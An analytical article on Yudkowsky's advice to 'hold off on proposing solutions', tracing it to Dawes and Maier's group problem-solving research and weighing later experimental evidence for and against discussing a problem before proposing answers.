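# "Hold Off On Proposing Solutions": Yudkowsky's advice, its evidence and its use in AI alignment

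## What the 2007 post says and where it comes from

"Hold off on proposing solutions" is advice to discuss or study a problem thoroughly before suggesting any answer to it. The phrase is the title of a short blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. He published the post on 17 October 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. It is now on LessWrong, the discussion forum he founded in 2009, along with the rest of his essays.

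Yudkowsky took the advice from Robyn Dawes (1936–2010), a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and much of the post is one long quotation from Dawes's 1988 book *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*. The book won the William James Award of a division of the American Psychological Association in 1990, according to Carnegie Mellon University's page *Robyn Dawes*. Dawes was reporting the work of Norman Maier (1900–1977), a psychologist at the University of Michigan who began by studying reasoning in rats and turned to the problems of industry in the 1950s. Maier had noticed that members of a group start proposing solutions as soon as they start talking. The discussion then turns to the merits of those proposals, people grow attached to their own, and better ones never come up. His remedy, which Dawes calls Maier's edict, was for a group to discuss the problem as thoroughly as it can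 before suggesting any solutions.

The edict rests on the problem-first view, the more general claim that people find better solutions if they study the problem before proposing any. The opposing propose-and-test view is that people learn what the problem is by proposing solutions early and seeing how they fail. Yudkowsky took the problem-first view and applied it to the question of how to build an AI that is good for the world, a very hard problem and a much larger one than Maier's groups faced. He complained that most people settle it within fifteen seconds.

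### The assembly-line problem

Dawes illustrates the edict with a role-playing exercise. Three employees of unequal ability rotate among three jobs on an assembly line. The ablest, who is also the most dominant, wants rotation because he dreads boredom. The least able knows that the other two do the harder jobs better than he does, and has gone along with rotation because the ablest dominates him. An efficiency expert observes that productivity would rise by 20% if the ablest man took the hardest job and the least able took the easiest, and recommends that they stop rotating. Players take the parts of the three employees and a foreman, and discuss the recommendation.

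Dawes writes that groups without the edict immediately start arguing about productivity versus autonomy and relief from boredom. Groups with the edict are much more likely to find another arrangement, in which the two more able workers swap jobs with each other and the least able stays on the easiest job. This arrangement raises productivity by 19%.

| Arrangement | Output (full rotation = 100) | Variety of work |
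|---|---|---|
| All three rotate | 100 | Three jobs for everyone |
| Only the two abler workers rotate | 119 | Two jobs each for the abler pair, one for the least able |
| Nobody rotates | 120 | One job each |

Taking the least able worker out of the rotation gains 19 points, and stopping the other two from swapping gains only one more. So nearly all of the lost output came from one man's turns at jobs he did badly. The middle arrangement keeps 19/20 of the gain that the expert promised. It also keeps most of what rotation was for, since the man who minds boredom most still has two jobs to move between, and the man who loses rotation altogether had only put up with it. (Dawes does not report what the third worker wants.)

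People arguing over whether to rotate will have trouble seeing this, because both of their options treat the three workers as a unit. They end up debating how much output to give up to make the work less boring for all three. To resolve the conflict, they need to know which workers' turns reduce output and which workers get bored, but neither side has much reason to ask while it is defending a position. An answer like this, which meets the main concerns of both sides instead of choosing between their opening positions, is called an integrative solution.

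The exercise is somewhat favorable to the edict, because a good answer exists, the story includes the facts needed to find it, and a group can finish in one sitting. Dawes restricts his firm claim to problems with "objectively defined good solutions", and the exercise fits that description only loosely. The expert's plan is a point better on output alone, so the swap is the better answer only if some relief from boredom is worth a percent of output. That is a sensible view, but whoever scored the exercise had to assume it. The players also start with the expert's solution in front of them, so the edict could stop them from taking sides on it but could not keep the discussion free of proposals.

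### What the quotation leaves out

Dawes gives no success rates, so "a much higher probability" could mean a rise from 5% to 25% or from 40% to 90%. He also does not say how many groups took part, how long they talked, or whether the groups with the edict talked for longer.

Dawes's only evidence about very tough problems, which matter most for Yudkowsky's purposes, is his own experience. He had often used the edict with groups he led, particularly when they faced a very tough problem, because people are then most apt to propose solutions immediately. He thought it helped, but says he had "no objective criterion" for judging the results. After quoting Dawes, Yudkowsky adds that the trouble "gets worse and worse the tougher the problem becomes". His evidence for this is Dawes's impression and his own encounters with people who hold instant theories of AI.

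Readers have also had trouble finding the passage, which Yudkowsky cites to pages 55–56 of the 1988 first edition. A commenter called MarkusQ looked through a copy of the book and ran a full-text search on Google Books, and found no mention of Maier's work in either. Another, MiaNetmaking, could not see the passage in the second edition. The most likely explanation is that both were searching a later version, which is a different book. Harris (2002), in a review of *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, describes the 2001 version, which Dawes wrote with Reid Hastie, as "a new work" under the old title, and notes that the first edition was long out of print. Failing to find the passage in a later copy is therefore weak evidence against the quotation.

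MarkusQ also had trouble finding the original experiment. He knew that Maier often used an exercise called "Changing Work Procedures", but he found no publication by Maier that matched Dawes's description, though he had not searched exhaustively. Dawes cites none in the quoted passage, so readers of the post can't use his summary to find Maier's data.

### From a group to a single mind

After the quotation, Yudkowsky makes his own argument. His examples are people who think they know exactly how to build a general AI but could not build a program that reads printed letters, non-physicists with their own theories of physics, and evolutionary biologists' acquaintances who offer an instant solution to any open problem, usually by "postulating group selection" (the idea that traits spread because they benefit groups). These are all individuals who arrived at an answer by themselves, rather than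 discussion groups.

Yudkowsky gives them a stricter rule than Maier's edict against suggesting solutions, recommending that they hold off on even *thinking* of an answer. A player in the assembly-line exercise could have had a favourite solution in mind from the start and still obeyed the edict by keeping quiet. Even a large and well-documented effect in Maier's groups would therefore leave the stricter rule untested, and the post contains no experiment on people working alone.

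Part of Dawes's explanation also depends on other people being present. In a meeting, discussing proposals uses up time the group could have spent on the problem, and someone who has argued for an idea in front of colleagues has a stake in it. Some of this may also apply to a person thinking alone, since people grow fond of ideas they have told nobody about. The LessWrong wiki's summary, which appears in the 2011 rerun of *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*, describes a mechanism for individuals, in which premature solutions add weak conclusions to the pool of facts a person reasons from and tilt the whole pool towards those conclusions. This is plausible, but it differs from the mechanism Dawes described and would need its own evidence.

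It is also harder to check whether one person thinking alone is keeping to the edict, whereas a foreman can hear whether a group is. A commenter called Lewsome pointed out that for one person, holding back a thought is more or less meditation, which most people find difficult. Yudkowsky concedes that his method is the harder one. Another commenter, Eddieosh, had just finished a three-day course in TRIZ, an engineering method for solving problems. He passed on a milder rule, which is to write down the solutions that come to mind, use them to examine the problem a little further, and carry on. This rule is much easier to follow, and because it makes use of early solutions, it is somewhat closer to the propose-and-test view.

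### The bottom line and the half second

Yudkowsky's main argument for why an early answer does so much harm to someone thinking alone comes from an essay he had posted nineteen days earlier. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" who wants to persuade people that a diamond is in box B and not in box A. The arguer writes this conclusion at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B. The signs may all be real, but they cannot make the conclusion more likely to be true, because he fixed it before he looked for them. An honest investigator lists the signs on both boxes before writing down a probability, so her conclusion depends on the evidence. By the same reasoning, if a person settles on a plan after a moment's thought, the plan is only as good as that brief thinking, however many good arguments for it they find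 afterwards.

This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to conclusions that are final. The arguer in *The Bottom Line* writes his conclusion in ink and cannot change it. Someone who writes down a tentative answer, looks for arguments on both sides and drops the answer if they go against it has let those arguments affect the result. *Against the Bottom Line*, a LessWrong discussion, raises the case of such tentative answers and emphasizes the procedure that produced the conclusion: "how good was that algorithm?" Whether early answers do harm then depends on how often people revise them, and Yudkowsky needs evidence that they seldom do.

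He cites a 1992 study by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who asked 24 colleagues choosing between two job offers to estimate the probability that they would take one over the other. Their average confidence in the predicted choice was 66%. At that rate, about eight of the 24 would have taken the job they thought less likely, but only one did. In a companion essay, *We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think*, Yudkowsky recalls that the result changed how he thought, because he realized that once he could guess what his answer would be, he had probably already decided. He adds that people can usually make that guess within half a second of hearing a question, and concludes that they have only that half second in which to be intelligent.

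Yudkowsky added the half second himself. Griffin and Tversky's colleagues already had their offers and may have been weighing them for days, so the study cannot show how quickly anyone decided, or that they chose badly. Tversky explains the result differently in *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), a report to a US Air Force research office that includes a draft of the paper. When the arguments favour job A by about two to one, people say they are two-thirds sure of taking it. But they will take job A almost every time if it has even a small, clear advantage, unless their state of mind changes a great deal. On this account, the colleagues misjudged how likely they were to take each job, and they stayed with their first preference because their reasons for it had not changed.

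In the draft, Tversky and Griffin also warn against generalising. They write that people who predict their own behaviour in an unfamiliar situation are "quite overconfident", meaning that they depart from their predictions more often than they expect. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, reports overconfidence of roughly 10 to 15 percent when people made a variety of predictions about their own and others' behaviour. But in an experiment from the draft, students predicted their own moves in a game of cooperation and betrayal with 84% confidence and were right 81% of the time, which is almost perfect calibration. The direction of the error evidently depends on the task, and an unsolved research problem is a very unfamiliar one.

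Even studies of job-hunting do not always produce the result Yudkowsky relied on. Wells and Iyengar (2005), in *Positive illusions of preference consistency*, surveyed graduating students three times between the autumn of 2001 and May 2002, starting with 548 students, and asked each time for up to ten attributes of their ideal job. On average, only about a quarter of the distinct attributes a student named across the first and last surveys appeared in both. Yet the students rated the constancy of their preferences slightly above the middle of a nine-point scale, and those ratings had almost no relation to how constant their lists were (a correlation of 0.07). Lists written from memory will exaggerate change, because people forget to mention things they still want, but these students still seem to have changed their minds more often than they thought.

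Yudkowsky's argument depends on the claim that people change their minds less often than they *should*. This may well be true, but the 24 job choices do not show it. To test it, a study would have to compare people's final choices with better ones. Yudkowsky asserts something close to the claim when he says that once an idea is in someone's head, it will probably take far too much evidence to get it out. This is why he thinks holding off is more powerful than the usual scientific virtue of giving up an opinion when the evidence goes against it.

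### Delay, or more time?

A commenter called Constant2 worried that the advice was the opposite of "avoid analysis paralysis". Rolf_Nelson2 answered by separating how much time to spend on a problem from how to divide that time. Analysis paralysis means spending too much time in total. Under Maier's edict, a group spends a larger share of whatever time it has on the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Nelson reasoned that Maier's players presumably had a fixed amount of time, so the groups with the edict did better because they used some of it to learn the problem.

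This distinction is useful, but it rests partly on an assumption ("presumably"), since Dawes does not report the times. It also fits Maier's groups better than Yudkowsky's own examples. Yudkowsky ends by saying that half a minute would be an improvement over half a second, which is sixty times as much thinking in total. A stranger who proposes a solution to AI in the middle of a conversation has no fixed meeting time to fill. For him, delaying the answer means thinking for longer, and the longer thinking could account for all of the benefit. Only a comparison that holds *T* equal can show that the delay itself helps.

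It is also not obvious what people should do during *t*. A commenter called ameriver had trouble imagining a group discussing a problem for five or ten minutes without proposing anything, and asked for an example. TheOtherDave, who does systems engineering, replied that he asks clients how they could tell that the problem had been solved, and rephrases the question until someone tries to answer it. Once he handed a client his pen and asked whether it was the solution. The client said no. He asked how they knew, and eventually somebody said that it didn't do X, so he took the pen back and wrote down "has to do X". After a couple of rounds, they began to tell him what their problem was. The pen was a proposed solution, but too absurd for anyone to get attached to, and the clients worked out what they needed by rejecting it.

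## The case for discussing the problem first: Maier's experiments

Dawes reported Maier's conclusion but little of his reasoning. Maier (1967) explains it in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, a review of more than fifteen years of experiments, many of them his own. Psychologists had long disagreed about whether groups solve problems better than individuals do, and Maier argued that it depends largely on how the leader runs the discussion. A group knows more than any one of its members, and because its members get stuck in different ways, they can help each other get unstuck. But groups also tend to turn to solutions before examining the problem, which Maier called solution-mindedness. He held that when a leader delays discussion of solutions, the group reaches better ones and its members accept them more readily.

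### From solving the problem to winning the argument

At the start of a meeting, everyone wants to find an answer. Once several options have been proposed, people begin to prefer one and then want to defend it. They try to convert the undecided and refute their opponents, and winning gradually becomes the goal. The group can make a worse decision as a result, because the option that wins may not be a good one.

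Maier also writes that in most groups without a leader one person comes to dominate, by talking more than the rest, by being persuasive, or by refusing to give way until the others are tired. These abilities are unrelated to skill at solving problems, so a member who would have found the best answer alone may fail to get it adopted. Appointing a leader doesn't prevent this. Maier and his frequent collaborator L. Richard Hoffman found that being appointed is enough to make a person dominate the discussion.

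People who argue over solutions are also often trying to solve different problems without realizing it. Maier thought a group should agree on its goal and the obstacles to it before expecting to agree on a solution. In the assembly-line problem, for instance, the group argues over rotation without noticing that one worker's boredom and another's low output are separate obstacles.

Maier's most striking case of a group finding an unexpected answer concerns a new truck. Supervisors in the telephone industry would carefully assess everyone's needs and give the truck to one driver, and the rest of the crew would call the decision unfair. When crews decided for themselves, Maier says, they always reshuffled all the trucks so that several people ended up with a better one, which the supervisors never thought of doing. This is a good example of an integrative solution, but it compares a boss deciding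 with a crew deciding. We can't tell from it whether the crews held off on proposing solutions or, if they did, whether that was why they did well.

Maier blames people's commitment to proposals, but people can voice an idea without committing to it. A good discussion, as he describes it, includes short speeches, listening in order to understand, and "trying out ideas on one another". In a bad discussion, people sell opinions they have already formed. So a group could suggest ideas from the start and still be doing what Maier wanted. The edict prevents commitment bluntly, by leaving people no proposals to commit to. Maier also recommends a gentler method, in which the leader accepts every contribution without judging it and writes it on a blackboard so that it stays under consideration.

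### Counting comments

Hoffman and Maier tried to measure how a solution gains ground in a discussion. They studied groups of three or four people with no leader, and computed a valence index for each proposed solution. This is the number of favourable comments *F* minus the number of unfavourable comments *U*:

*V* = *F* − *U*

Comments that only describe or explore a solution do not count. As an invented example, suppose three colleagues spend twenty minutes deciding how to share out night shifts, and an observer keeps this tally:

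| Proposal | First raised | Favourable | Unfavourable | Valence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns in a fixed order | Minute 1 | 22 | 7 | 15 |
| Pay extra and ask for volunteers | Minute 4 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Trade night shifts for extra holiday | Minute 18 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Maier reports that about 85% of the time, groups adopt the first solution to reach a score of 15, whatever its quality, and everyone is satisfied with it. These colleagues will therefore probably take turns. The holiday trade has a better ratio, with five of its six comments favourable against 22 of 29 for taking turns, but it came up too late to collect many comments. Maier thinks a group stops gathering ideas and starts deciding once a solution reaches 15. A better solution that arrives afterwards is unlikely to get serious consideration. He adds that the threshold does not change much with the problem or the exact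 size of the group.

Because the index is a total, it tends to favour whatever people have discussed longest, which gives early proposals an advantage. It also favours whatever the most talkative person likes. A single member could push an idea to 15 if the other two kept quiet.

Maier treats valence as a force that helps decide the outcome, but the 85% figure could also arise if comments merely reflected what people already wanted. Three colleagues who all liked taking turns from the start would praise the idea and then choose it. Their comments would predict the choice well even if nobody had changed their mind. Maier partly answers this by pointing out that the index does not measure how many people support a solution, since a vocal minority can drive it up. If such minorities often got their way, that would be good evidence that the talk itself matters. But he does not say how often they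 did, and the silent majority may not have cared much.

The review also leaves out how many groups the 85% is based on and whether Hoffman and Maier set the threshold at 15 before or after they knew which solutions the groups had adopted. The order matters because a threshold chosen to fit one set of discussions will usually fit the next set less well.

A later comparison gives the index some support. Hoffman and Kleinman (1994), in *Individual and Group in Group Problem Solving*, used 42 decision-making groups to compare the group's total with rival models based on how support is spread among individual members. The rival models predicted decisions to some extent, but the group total consistently accounted for more of what happened. This counts somewhat against the idea that comments only reveal private preferences, since a model closer to those preferences should then have done at least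 as well. But the group total could predict decisions better without causing them. To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to change the comments, perhaps by having an accomplice praise a randomly chosen solution, and see whether more groups adopted it. Both accounts are probably partly true, in that people praise what they already like and thereby make it harder for anyone to raise an alternative.

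Even if valence does cause adoption, that is mainly a reason to delay *judging* solutions. Hoffman and Maier seem to have drawn this lesson in their 1964 paper on the index. According to Viney's 1977 master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, *The Effect of Procedural Planning and Brainstorming Techniques on Group Performance*, they concluded that evaluating suggestions as they appear can promote a mediocre solution, eliminate a good one, or make people forget some suggestions. A group can avoid these problems by collecting ideas from the first minute and judging them later.

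The edict doesn't remove the danger either. A group could discuss its problem for half an hour, hear one proposal, and praise it until it reaches 15 within five minutes. The discussion would help only if it made that proposal better than the one the group would have started with.

### Three ways to slow a group down

The case for the edict therefore depends on evidence that working on the problem improves the solutions. Maier cites three works for his claim that delaying solution-mindedness improves both quality and acceptance. Two are his own books, on appraisal interviews and on running meetings. The third is a paper he wrote with A. R. Solem, *Improving Solutions by Turning Choice Situations into Problems* (1962). In a choice situation, people start with a fixed set of options, such as accepting or rejecting an expert's plan.

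Maier and Solem suspected that the pressure to reach a solution keeps people from discussing the problem and how to approach it. According to Viney's summary of the experiment, they required groups to air everyone's views, list the important factors in the problem, and then base their solution on that list. These groups came up with more creative solutions, and the difference was statistically significant. Viney does not give the number of groups or the size of the improvement.

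This experiment is the closest of Maier's early ones to the edict, but it may not have kept proposals out of the discussion. People who already know the options are quite likely to say which one they prefer when they air their views. The procedure also gave quiet members a turn to speak, put the relevant factors in front of everyone, and may have made the discussion longer. Any of these changes could have produced the more creative solutions, and only the last two have much to do with studying the problem first.

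Five years earlier, Norman Maier and Richard Maier had compared "free" discussions with "developmental" ones, in which the group divides its task into sub-problems. They wanted to separate feelings from facts and ensure that each part of the problem received attention. In a free discussion, people often talk past each other because they are dealing with different parts of the problem. In a group choosing a new office, for example, one member might talk about rent while another replies about the journey to work. The developmental groups reached better solutions, though Viney again gives no figures.

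This is decent evidence for orderly discussion but weaker evidence for holding off on solutions, because a group working through sub-problems can propose an answer to each one as soon as it comes up. Dividing the problem could help by keeping everyone on the same subject, even if no one delays a proposal.

Viney does give a number for the remaining experiment, which Maier and Hoffman published in 1960 as *Quality of First and Second Solutions in Group Problem Solving*. They asked groups with untrained leaders to solve a problem, and then to solve it again in a different way. The second solution was inventive about 3.5 to 5 times as often as the first. (Maier's review cites a different paper for this result, which he and Hoffman published the same year on trained discussion leaders.) The ratio is large, but we can't tell from it how often groups succeeded. If the increase was fivefold, at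 most a fifth of the first solutions were inventive, and the share could have been far lower.

Maier's explanation is that the dominant person had won his point with the first solution, so he stopped dominating and let the others think. This fits his theory well, but the groups had also spent more time on the problem by then, and they may have learned something about it from working out their first answer, as the propose-and-test view would predict. A group that has already used the obvious answer also has to look for a less obvious one, which is more likely to count as inventive.

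Whichever explanation is right, the result supports continuing after a first proposal. The groups proposed a solution, argued about it and adopted it, which is the sequence the edict is meant to prevent, and then found a better one when asked. So a simple request was enough here to undo much of the damage from attachment to an early idea. A test of the edict would need a second set of groups with the same total time, who spent the first part discussing the problem and then produced a single solution.

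The experiment does fill a gap in the argument from valence. If groups settle on the first solution to gather enough support, they lose something only when they could have found a better one. Maier and Hoffman showed that groups often could. Their groups had stopped too early and resumed work only when someone outside the group told them to.

### When groups receive only the instruction

Maier and Solem made their groups follow the three steps, so their result cannot show what happens when people are only told a rule like the edict and have to apply it themselves, as Yudkowsky's readers do.

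There is some reason to think many would not apply it. Viney cites a 1962 experiment by G. H. Shure and colleagues in which groups gave planning a lower priority than doing the task, even when members knew planning would help and could easily have done it. Planning how to work differs from studying the problem, but both require people to put off the part they are eager to start.

If few groups follow their instructions, an experiment can miss a real benefit. Suppose that looking for obstacles first raises a group's chance of a good solution by 40 percentage points, but only a quarter of the groups told to do this do it. The average gain across all the groups told to look for obstacles first is then 10 points. With 50 groups under each set of instructions, a 10-point difference can easily arise by chance, so the experimenter could not tell that the method worked.

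But a method that does nothing would also produce weak results, and blaming low compliance would then be a convenient excuse. Comparing groups that complied with groups that didn't would not resolve this, because groups patient enough to follow an awkward instruction may be better at solving problems anyway. A convincing test would randomly assign groups to training in the procedure or equally long training in something else, check that the first set followed the procedure, and compare the results. Maier's other work is somewhat encouraging, since Viney lists Maier's 1960 study of trained leaders, conducted with Hoffman, among those that found improved solutions. But those leaders were using the developmental method, so their success is better evidence for training and structure than for withholding proposals.

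Even groups that comply with an instruction to plan first may not benefit from it. In *Effects of Task Performance Strategies on Group Performance Effectiveness* (1974), Hackman, Weiss and Brousseau found that a planning period helped groups whose members held different information, while groups whose members all had the same information did better when told to skip it.

If low compliance explains a weak result, the principle may still be right, but the claim that *stating* the rule is enough becomes weaker. Most people who hear the edict hear it once, with no training, so the relevant number for them is the average gain among everyone who receives the instruction. Dawes used the edict with groups he led himself, so he could stop anyone who proposed a solution too early. Maier wanted a skilled leader to do the same.

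He also asked that leader to "refrain from thinking about solutions", which is almost exactly what Yudkowsky asks of his readers. In Maier's scheme, however, the leader can do this because the other members come up with the solutions, whereas someone working alone has to do both jobs.

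## The case for proposing early, and what later experiments show

Maier's advice assumes that a group can learn what its problem is by talking about it. On the propose-and-test view, talking often isn't enough, because people notice many requirements only when they see a proposal that fails to meet them. For example, TheOtherDave's clients could reject his pen before they could describe what they needed.

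### Learning from a draft

A programmer who commented on Yudkowsky's post describes how careful questioning can fall short. The programmer knew the users' field well, asked them several times what the software was for, and wrote little stories to check the answers, but early usability tests could still force major changes. On one project, the programmer mocked up the new system on paper, with pretend e-mails, and persuaded a manager to try it. When the manager opened an e-mail and began to save the attached files, they realized that nobody needed the software and cancelled the project.

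This programmer had followed the problem-first advice and still missed the most important fact about the problem. Trying out the mock-up revealed it almost at once. One more question might have revealed it too, but it is hard to know which question to ask.

A mock-up like this takes little effort to build, and it fails quickly and visibly. People learn much less from a proposal that takes years to fail, or whose failure they can explain away. The propose-and-test view therefore depends partly on how good the available tests are.

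Another LessWrong commenter, who had worked for an architect, thought there was "literally no possible way" to solve even a moderately complex design problem except by repeated drafts. The firm drew up several designs that suited the client's goals, the site and the budget. It then chose the best, added features that worked better in the others, and revised the result as the client responded and it learned more about the site. The commenter argued that people can hold only so much information in mind at once, and that a proposed solution gives them a framework to attach it to. The commenter suggested making several proposals to reduce the danger of getting stuck on one.

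This is a good description of design work, but it also partly supports the problem-first view. The architects knew the client's goals and resources before they drew anything, and a designer with several drafts has less reason to defend any one of them. Someone who proposes a single answer at the start of a meeting has neither advantage.

### Finding the need and the solution together

Von Hippel and von Krogh (2016), in *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"*, go further and argue that people often solve problems they never formulated. Their main example is the rolling suitcase. In 1970 Bernard Sadow, a luggage company employee, was carrying two heavy suitcases through an airport when he saw a worker easily rolling a machine on a wheeled skid. He told his wife that luggage needed the same thing, and at work he attached casters and a strap to a large suitcase. On their account, he discovered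 the need and its solution together.

They call such a pair viable if the benefit *b* of meeting the need is at least as great as the cost *c* of the solution:

*b* ≥ *c*

A person who notices a promising pair only has to check it against their own situation. They don't have to formulate a problem, and they avoid the limits that any formulation puts on the answers. For instance, a firm that asks how to make chemical X more cheaply will probably not discover that it could change its production process and stop using X.

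The second point is a real difficulty for Maier's edict, because a group can settle on a bad description of its problem as easily as on a bad solution. Von Hippel had earlier studied two new machines that engineers built to fixed specifications. Both failed repeatedly in the factory, most often because the specifications left out facts about conditions there. Von Hippel and von Krogh also quote a 1983 argument by Volkema that people seldom reformulate a problem once they have started on one version of it. Volkema concluded that they should choose the first version very carefully, but one could equally conclude that they should test it early by trying to solve it.

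The suitcase example is weaker evidence. Sadow was carrying heavy luggage, so the problem was already obvious to him and he did not need to formulate it. Successful inventions are also a biased sample, because people rarely describe the need-solution pairs that failed. Von Hippel and von Krogh acknowledge that they have only illustrative examples.

Their test for viability is also easy to pass, since a solution only has to be worth having. Maier complained that groups adopt such a solution and never find a better one. In the assembly-line problem, the expert's plan to end rotation might well be viable, but letting the two abler workers swap jobs would still be better.

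A later experiment shows that people do find solutions in this way. Stock-Homburg, Heald and colleagues (2020), in *Need-solution pair recognition by household sector individuals*, varied how freely people could reason about the uses of objects. When the objects were unfamiliar and nobody had set a problem, participants discovered more need–solution pairs than solutions to problems they had identified first. But the experiment measured how often people make such discoveries, while a group facing a set problem wants to know how good its answer will be. Von Hippel and von Krogh themselves expect the method to work best when many different pairs would be acceptable. When constraints rule out most pairs, they think formulating the problem first may well be more efficient.

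### Writing early ideas down

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post suggest writing early solutions down, setting them aside and going back to the problem, a compromise close to Eddieosh's TRIZ rule. One reader says this is easier than a ban. Another recalls trying to apply Yudkowsky's advice at a dinner party, where the other guests kept asking to propose just one solution and promised not to get attached to it. With the compromise, they could have written the solution down and gone back to the problem.

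The committee that standardized the programming language Common Lisp seems to have used a version of this. According to another commenter, the committee had many problems to settle, and Larry Masinter required its members to describe each problem separately from any solutions they proposed, though they could propose whatever they wanted. The committee's write-ups are online, but the commenter was not sure how useful they would be to anyone studying the practice.

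If the group then returns to the problem, writing ideas down should largely keep the discussion from turning to the merits of early proposals, which is the first harm Dawes lists. It also avoids a drawback of the edict, under which people may forget good ideas while they wait, or stop listening because they are trying to remember them.

Writing ideas on a blackboard does less to prevent attachment. An idea still belongs to the person who suggested it, and everyone else now knows what that person favours. People may also miss better solutions if they keep thinking along the lines of the ideas already on the board. One reader thinks that quickly listing the obvious ideas can help by forcing people to think harder for new ones, but considers this an unreliable way to find better solutions.

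For someone working alone, the compromise does not address Yudkowsky's main worry. He thinks people have probably decided once they can guess their answer, and anyone who can write an answer down has already guessed it. If he is right, the note comes too late to prevent this. But the compromise gives people most of the benefit of the edict, with much smaller drawbacks, if they can treat their first guess as one option among several.

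### Groups that analysed first

In a 1983 study, communication researcher Randy Hirokawa looked for what distinguished successful groups from unsuccessful ones. Florida International University's *An Examination of Group Problem-Solving Effectiveness* summarizes the study. Eighty students with no training in group discussion formed 20 groups of four, and each group had 30 minutes to work out how to control speeding in a large city. Two officials from the National Highway Safety Administration rated each solution from 1 to 7 on whether it would work, whether it was affordable, and whether it avoided social and political trouble. Hirokawa counted a group as successful if it scored at least 6 on all three, and as unsuccessful if it scored no more than 2 on any of them. Five groups succeeded and four failed.

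He then classified everything the students said and tracked it across eight equal parts of the discussion. The successful groups analysed the problem before looking for a solution, while the unsuccessful groups started on a solution immediately.

If all five successful groups analysed first and none of the other four did, the probability of such a clean split by chance would be only 1 in 126. The probability of finding some such pattern would be somewhat higher, because Hirokawa looked at several kinds of comment. A larger problem is that he let the groups choose how to proceed. Patient, well-informed students may both analyse first and write good policy. The unsuccessful groups also made more hostile or otherwise negative remarks, so perhaps they were just getting on badly. Hirokawa also left out the 11 groups in the middle, and comparing only the extremes can make a modest relationship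 look dramatic.

He also found no common sequence of phases, even among the successful groups. So the result supports starting with the problem, but not following any fixed order after that.

Hirokawa and Dennis Gouran hold that a group has to perform four functions to reach a high-quality decision. First Look's *Functional Perspective on Group Decision Making*, a chapter outline, puts analysis of the problem first among them. Marc Orlitzky and Hirokawa pooled tests of this theory in a 2001 meta-analysis. Such research can show whether groups that analyse more also decide better, but it is much less suited to showing whether the analysis has to come first, since a group could do all its analysis while criticising its early proposals.

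### Hearing what others prefer

There is better evidence for one of the harms Maier described. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, used a hidden profile task, in which group members have to combine what they know to find the best option. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same three points in favour of Ann. Each also knows two points in favour of Beth that the others don't, which makes six in total. Everyone starts out preferring Ann, three points to two, but Beth would win six to three if they shared everything they knew.

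In three of the four experiments, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave some participants false information about which option the other members preferred, and told the rest nothing. Those who were told nothing were more likely to find the best option, because participants who thought they knew the others' preferences took less notice of the information that came up afterwards. The British Psychological Society similarly reports that groups that opened by saying which candidate they favoured were far less successful at sharing the information they needed. Mojzisch estimated that 90% of group discussions begin this way.

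This is much stronger evidence about cause than Hirokawa's comparison, because the experimenters decided who heard the preferences. It also shows that people stop listening when they think they know what the others prefer, a harm that does not depend on anyone's attachment to their own idea.

But the participants were given the options at the start, so these experiments support a narrower rule than the edict, that nobody should announce a favourite too early. A group could follow this rule and still list possible solutions from the first minute. The rule also suggests a better version of the compromise, in which people write their ideas down privately or submit them anonymously, so that the list does not reveal who prefers what.

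A hidden profile is also designed so that people's first preferences are wrong. When most people's first preference is right, hearing it early will do less damage and may save time. Hard problems are probably more like hidden profiles, though nobody can tell in advance how misleading first impressions of a given problem will be.

### Telling people to restate the problem

Reiter-Palmon and Murugavel (2018) ran the experiment closest to Maier's edict, reported in *The Effect of Problem Construction on Team Process and Creativity*. They asked 65 teams of three students to advise a student who was struggling with his coursework and other activities. Nineteen teams simply proposed a solution. The other 46 first restated the problem in as many ways as they could, either individually, as a team, or individually and then as a team. These three groups had similar results, so Reiter-Palmon and Murugavel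 combined them.

Trained raters, who did not know which instructions a team had received, scored the solutions from 1 to 5. Solution quality did not differ reliably between the two sets of teams. Restating the problem raised originality by about 0.4 points, judging from the published sums of squares, with a reported *p*-value of 0.078. That value matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.16. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.0, so the experiment is compatible with both no effect on originality and quite a large one. The abstract's claim that teams that restated the problem generated more original ideas is therefore too strong.

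The teams that restated the problem also reported less conflict and more satisfaction. Reiter-Palmon and Murugavel had expected this, reasoning that people often don't realize they understand a problem differently, and then quarrel over solutions. Maier had said much the same. These results are somewhat firmer, but the *p*-values again look one-sided, and only two of the five measures, outcome satisfaction and conflict over the task, would clearly pass the usual two-sided threshold of 0.05. Less conflict and more satisfaction are worth having, but Dawes recommended the edict because he thought it led to better solutions.

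The evidence may be better for individuals. Reiter-Palmon and Murugavel cite earlier experiments in which people working alone produced more creative solutions after they were told to work on defining the problem. These experiments are much closer to the situation Yudkowsky addresses than Maier's work is, but restating a problem is an active exercise, quite different from trying not to think of an answer.

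A study of managers points the other way. In *Microfoundations of Problem Solving*, 49 managers and entrepreneurs thought aloud while imagining that they led a small tribe under threat from invaders. An analysis of 48 of them found two styles:

| Share of thinking time | Problem-focused (28 people) | Solution-focused (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | 38% | 18% |
| Setting a direction | 25% | 26% |
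| Evaluating and deciding | 29% | 26% |
| Working out implementation and its results | 8% | 29% |

Raters scored each plan on how well it would save the tribe, and the solution-focused managers' plans scored about 14% higher, or roughly 0.8 points on a ten-point scale.

This does not show that the managers should have proposed solutions sooner. Both groups spent about a quarter of their time setting a direction, and the table does not show when they first did so. The successful managers stood out for working through how their plans would be carried out and what might go wrong. Raters probably also score detailed plans higher. Since the managers chose their own approach, the comparison has the same weakness as Hirokawa's.

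Still, it is a useful warning against spending too much of a limited time on the problem. It is also relevant to whether the edict works by delaying answers or by making people think longer. Managers who took longer scored better, and scores correlated slightly more strongly with time (0.46) than with style (0.40).

### Five minutes of planning

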